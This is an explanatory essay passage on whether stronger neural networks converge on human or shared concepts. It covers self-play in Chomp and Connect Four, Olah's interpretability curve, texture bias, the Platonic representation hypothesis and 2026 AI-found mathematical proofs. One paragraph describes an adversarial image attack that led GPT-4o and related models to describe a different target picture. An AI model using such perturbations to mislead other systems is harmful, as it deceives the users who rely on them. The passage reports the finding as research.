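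Kong and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style program by self-play, and a second version that also learned from the solver's answers. On each board, each version played 60 games against itself.

| Game | Self-play only: best moves | Self-play only: flawless games | With solver's answers: best moves | With solver's answers: flawless games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 | 84.9% | 0 |
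| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 | 94.8% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 | 100% | 60 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the version trained only by self-play got the first move wrong in every game. The Connect Four figures may overstate its errors, because the solver prefers faster wins, so a slower win could count as a mistake.

Self-play alone produced perfect play in sample games on square Chomp boards, probably because square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player removes everything except the top row and left column, then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. No comparably simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general. A learner may therefore recover a game's exact structure when that structure has a compact form, and otherwise learn rules that usually work.

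On the 10 × 11 board, the version with the solver's help never made a mistake from the normal starting position, but it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. Like KataGo, it was less reliable in positions that rarely came up in its own games, and its flawless games didn't reveal this.

Self-play can even reward mistakes. In Connect Four, the player in a theoretically lost position still won 14.4% of the time because the opponent failed to take advantage. The network then learned from those results as if the positions had been good. Kong and colleagues caution that they studied only two small games, with three training runs each. But the same process could help preserve KataGo's flaw, since an opponent that also evaluates a loop as safe is unlikely to attack it.

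## Do stronger learners come closer to human concepts or move away?

KataGo plays Go better than any professional but still misjudges a position that an amateur can read, so strength at a task does not guarantee human-like concepts. It might still make them more likely. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about capable learners, while much of the evidence on non-robust features comes from image classifiers of around 2019. If the gap between networks and people has narrowed since then, those classifiers' differences from people reflected an early stage of development, but that explanation is harder to defend if the gap has not narrowed.

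### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019), describes Olah's conjecture about how the gap changes as models get stronger. In its graph, people's ability to interpret a model starts high, dips, climbs to a peak near human-level performance and then falls again.

Interpretability starts high because a very simple model, such as a linear regression, is just a few coefficients that anyone can read. It dips because middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they learn confused approximations instead. More capacity should make the concepts clearer. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. If this trend continues, networks that approach human accuracy should rely more on the cues people use and make more of the mistakes people make. Past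 human level, Olah expects concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires the rise in Olah's interpretability curve. Whether it is compatible with the final fall depends on what "alien" means, and Olah uses the word in a fairly mild sense. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, he replied that it must have abstractions that Go players lack, but that he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expects the abstractions on the downward slope to be extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them, but increasingly hard to learn. People can use such concepts unless learning them takes more work than a person can do. evhub suspects that the fall appears only because the graph assumes an unaided human interpreter, and that with help from AI the curve might level off or keep rising.

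One weakness of the curve is that it measures strength on a single axis. A classifier can beat people on a standard test set but do worse than them on blurred photographs, so a defender of the curve could place it on either side of the peak after seeing its concepts. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, also thought the evidence for the climb was weak. Better classifiers seemed to have concepts close to ours, but nobody knew how the networks built them. A wide enough search for images that strongly activate a single neuron also turned up bizarre pictures that didn't resemble anything.

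In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people find stronger vision networks easier to interpret. They showed participants pictures that activate a unit of a network strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. None of the nine networks they tried was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the latest ones seemed harder. This is evidence against the idea that networks become steadily easier to interpret as they get stronger, but it isn't conclusive. A network that stores features in superposition spreads each one over many units, so its features can be clear even when its individual units are hard to interpret.

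### Shape, texture and mistakes

A test of visual cues avoids this problem because it uses only a network's answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. When the same design was trained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which makes texture useless, it chose the shape about 81% of the time. The original preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data.

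Scale has since closed much of this gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports that an image network of that size, trained on billions of pictures, chose the shape 87% of the time. Models that combine vision with language choose shape less often. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that rewording the prompt alone could move the share of shape answers from as low as 49% to as high as 72%. None of the models it tested reached the human figure. The effect of the prompt suggests that these models represent both shape and texture, and that the wording affects which one decides the answer.

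Besides preferring shape, a network can resemble people by making the same mistakes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people and networks on distorted pictures. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the distortions, but they still got different pictures wrong than people did. The networks' errors resembled one another's, even when their training methods had little in common. Networks trained on ten to a thousand times more images often made errors more like people's, which supports the view that stronger learners come closer to human concepts.

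Adversarial examples also still work on recent models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that, to several openly available networks, their details resembled those of a different target picture. They then showed the altered pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. By the study's measure, more than 90% of the attacks made the models describe the target instead. Each pixel value changed by at most 16 of 255 steps. A careful viewer might notice the changes but would not mistake the picture for the target. Models that can discuss a photograph were therefore still responding to patterns that people overlook. The study did not measure how much the same changes influence people, so it does not show that the gap is as wide as it was in 2019.

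### What robust training buys

Adversarial training brings networks closer to people more reliably than scale does. The clearest sign is Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes designed with a robust network could make people see a different animal. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted noise until a network represented it in nearly the same way as a real picture or sound. When the representations were matched at a late layer, people often could not recognise the result at all.

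Adversarial training made the matched inputs easier for people to recognise but did not remove the discrepancy. People also found a network's matched inputs easier to recognise when other networks did. Much of the discrepancy therefore came from peculiarities of individual networks. That is encouraging for convergence, since such peculiarities are not an alternative set of concepts that machines settle on.

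In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that fairly strong adversarial training cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from about 76% to about 63%. Yet robust networks often did better than standard ones when adapted to other image collections. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from patterns that are useful on ImageNet but less so elsewhere. If a capable learner is one that copes with new kinds of data, more human-like features may be part of what makes it capable. But the researchers chose which changes to an image the network should ignore, so it did not arrive at those features unprompted.

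### Human judgements and brain activity

Researchers can also compare people's judgements of which things are alike with distances in a network's representation. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) used judgements in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. A network's size and design made essentially no difference to how well it predicted their choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

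Brain recordings once seemed to show that stronger learners come closer to human concepts, because more accurate classifiers better predicted activity in the visual cortex. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) report that this trend has reversed in the inferotemporal cortex, the region most involved in recognising objects. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They found that as networks grew, their match to neural activity levelled off rather than declined, while their match to human behaviour kept improving.

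These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gokce and Schrimpf varied size and data while holding much else fixed, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared networks that different teams had built to win benchmarks. It is also easier for a network to match human behaviour on a recognition task than to match the arrangement of concepts behind that behaviour. Overall, stronger networks have moved only partly towards human concepts. They use shape more and sometimes make more human-like mistakes, but their individual units and their match to the brain have not improved correspondingly.

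### Do networks converge on one another?

A bolder claim is that all capable networks are approaching the same representation. Huh and colleagues (2024) named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so a network trained on either should eventually recover the same structure. The hypothesis resembles the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it does not cover human concepts.

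To test it, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. An image network represented the pictures, and a language model represented the captions. For each pair i, they listed the k pictures nearest to its picture in the image network, Aₖ(i), and the k captions nearest to its caption in the language model, Bₖ(i). The score is the share of items on both lists,

sᵢ = |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k,

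averaged over all pairs. With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that the lists have three items in common on average. The score was higher for more capable language models, although none of them had learned from pictures.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this collection was too small to test the claim. Among only about a thousand pictures, a photograph's nearest neighbour may have little in common with it, and two networks can pick the same neighbour because the collection has no better match. They kept the original queries but drew the neighbours from larger collections. The table gives scores for the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

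| Size of collection | Score for nearest 10 | Expected by chance | Score for nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 0.001 |

The two lists of ten shared about 1.35 items in the small collection, but only one item in about every 12 queries in the large one. That is still about 12,000 times chance, so the networks have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, however dense the collection. When they kept k at 1% of the collection, the score held steady. But 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000, so the steady score shows agreement about broad categories, not about which pictures are most alike.

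*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that when a collection grows and k stays fixed, each item's neighbourhood shrinks, so the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. That is correct, but scale can't be the whole explanation, because Koepke and colleagues found that two networks of the same kind, such as two image networks, kept agreeing when the collection grew in the same way.

Another criticism concerns comparisons between networks of different sizes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises a finding by Gröger and colleagues that similarity scores rise with network size, and with searching many layers for a good match, even without any real convergence. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that inputs no longer corresponded and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement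 of representations largely lost their upward trend, while measures based on nearest neighbours kept it. Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving trend reflects fine detail, because ten neighbours out of a thousand is a coarse measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that the overall trend keeps its direction when the data are prepared as Huh and colleagues did, and leaves the matter open.

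Researchers also disagree about whether language models still move closer to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent models and that richer captions do not produce fine-grained agreement. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues for newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. In their tests, a separately trained image network and language model could agree more than the two halves of a model trained to match pictures with text, but still much less than two networks of the same kind.

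Captions matter because each one records only part of a scene. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that noise weakens the correlation between two measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

If two networks' representations of a scene correlate at 0.8, but captions have a reliability of 0.5 and pictures 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.45, or about 0.54. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) applied this sort of correction to two datasets, which changed both the ranking of the models and the interpretation of the trend with size. A low score may therefore reflect a poor caption as much as a difference in representations, and a rising score may reflect a model's growing ability to ignore incidental wording.

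### Agreement without people

These scores compare networks only with each other. Two image networks could have identical lists of neighbours and still group animals by a pattern no one has noticed, just as adversarial examples transfer between networks whose users see nothing wrong. In the distorted-picture experiments, the networks made the same mistakes, which people did not share. Networks may agree because their data and training are similar, without having learned any concept that people could use.

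Agreement between a language model and an image network is somewhat better evidence that the image network has learned human concepts. Captions are in human language, so they mostly record distinctions that people draw, and they rarely mention the traces a camera leaves. If a network trained only on pictures groups them as a language model groups their captions, it has probably learned some of those distinctions. Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that this holds for broad categories. These are the easiest part of the existing-concepts reading to satisfy, but a network can satisfy that part without being trained on labels.

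Disagreement between networks also doesn't mean that either has alien concepts. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, for which the image network retrieves cars in the same pose and the language model retrieves captions about the same model of car. People have concepts of both pose and model. The networks differ in which one determines similarity, which is a problem for Maxwell's unique abstraction hypothesis but is consistent with his weaker claim that there are several good summaries to choose from. Koepke and colleagues prefer to speak of overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular animal perceives it, such as heat gradients for a tick or echoes for a bat.

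Brains would be a natural way to connect the two questions. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, and derives a prediction from their hypothesis. If brains share the representation networks are approaching, then whatever brings networks closer together, such as size and competence, should also bring them closer to brain activity. In vision, the plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf found counts against the simplest version of that prediction.

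### Mathematics that people then digested

The usable-concepts reading depends on whether people can learn what a machine has found, and mathematicians had many chances to try in 2026. One involved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps, functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map that can be reversed near every point can be reversed everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that, by Alpöge's account, Akhil Mathew raised the question and the AI system Claude Fable did work that led to the answer.

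Anyone can check that the map works. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it isn't reversible overall. A short calculation confirms the other requirement, that it is reversible near every point. But for a map of this complexity, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel, and it isn't clear from the formula why they do.

The mathematician Terence Tao gave a reason the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Drawing on geometric explanations that had already appeared, he rebuilds the map from the multiplication of simple polynomials. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic Q gives a cubic. The operation is not reversible overall, because someone who sees only the cubic (z − w)(z − 2w)(z − 3w) cannot tell which of the three factors was L. But it is reversible locally. If L was z − w, a slight change to L and Q moves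 L's root only slightly from 1, so it can still be told apart from the roots near 2 and 3. An extra condition keeps L and Q from sharing a root and fixes how they divide a constant factor between them.

The conjecture concerns maps from an ordinary coordinate space to itself, and the pairs that meet this condition are not equivalent to such a space. Tao therefore restricts the construction to a three-dimensional slice that is. There are three kinds of slice, and one works. He can verify this with algebra but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen instead use simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but they leave the coefficients as an open problem. Most of what looked like a miracle rests on ideas from school algebra, though experts can verify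 a small part of it that they cannot yet explain.

A proof about the 3SUM problem gives a better view of what the machine itself produced. The problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and much of a research field rested on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and a similar improvement for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The 3SUM result matters because it breaks the n² barrier, not because it saves much time. For a million numbers, the new exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps, and enormous constant factors would outweigh that saving.

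An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm during a session of 16 million output tokens without human input. It had been asked to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The algorithm's central idea is a way to multiply two large tables of numbers when only a few entries of the result are needed. Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm, based on a 1981 identity by Arnold Schönhage, splits the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones. The new method skips every branch that none of the wanted entries depends on. This saves work because many wanted entries share the same branches.

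People already knew each of these ideas. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They say the model's algorithm is essentially the one in their paper, with a different presentation and different numerical settings. They replaced one of the model's arguments with known results and extended the method to a harder version of the problem, where the wanted entries are not known in advance. So the discovery looks like 9.Bg5 in the chess study, a combination of familiar parts that experts had missed. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

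Other proofs were much harder to understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for years. She called the new code central to the proof "some alien craziness" and still suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists. But she also complained of irrelevant citations and of claims scattered throughout the paper. Bad writing therefore accounts for some of the strangeness, and after one day it was too soon to call any concept in the proof unlearnable.

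Within a month, mathematicians had made good progress on another of the October results, a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would be troublesome exceptions in the theory of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports a series of simpler proofs, one only three pages long. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed no human originality for it. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and returns with questions when he gets stuck. Kerr works much like the assisted interpreter that evhub expected to keep Olah's curve from falling.

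These cases favour the usable-concepts reading, but mathematics is more likely to support it than other fields are. A proof needs steps that a reader or a proof checker can verify, whereas a chess program only has to choose a good move. The examples also include only proofs that people managed to understand, and nobody has reported what share of the October proofs that is. Simplifying can also leave out results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked with Claude on algorithms that were slightly faster but significantly more complicated, and deliberately omitted them from the paper.

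A readable proof shows that people can reach the result through concepts they can use, but not that the machine used those concepts. Tao's polynomials explain why the counterexample exists, but he does not claim that Fable found it by thinking about them, and a very different search could have ended at the same formula. The 3SUM algorithm is better evidence because the model's own output already contained the main idea, but a written argument doesn't record the representations that guided the search. To identify those, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity while it worked and change the supposed concept to see whether the search went elsewhere. If they found Schönhage's identity there, it would not be an independent discovery the way AlphaZero's king safety was, because these models learned their mathematics largely from human writing.
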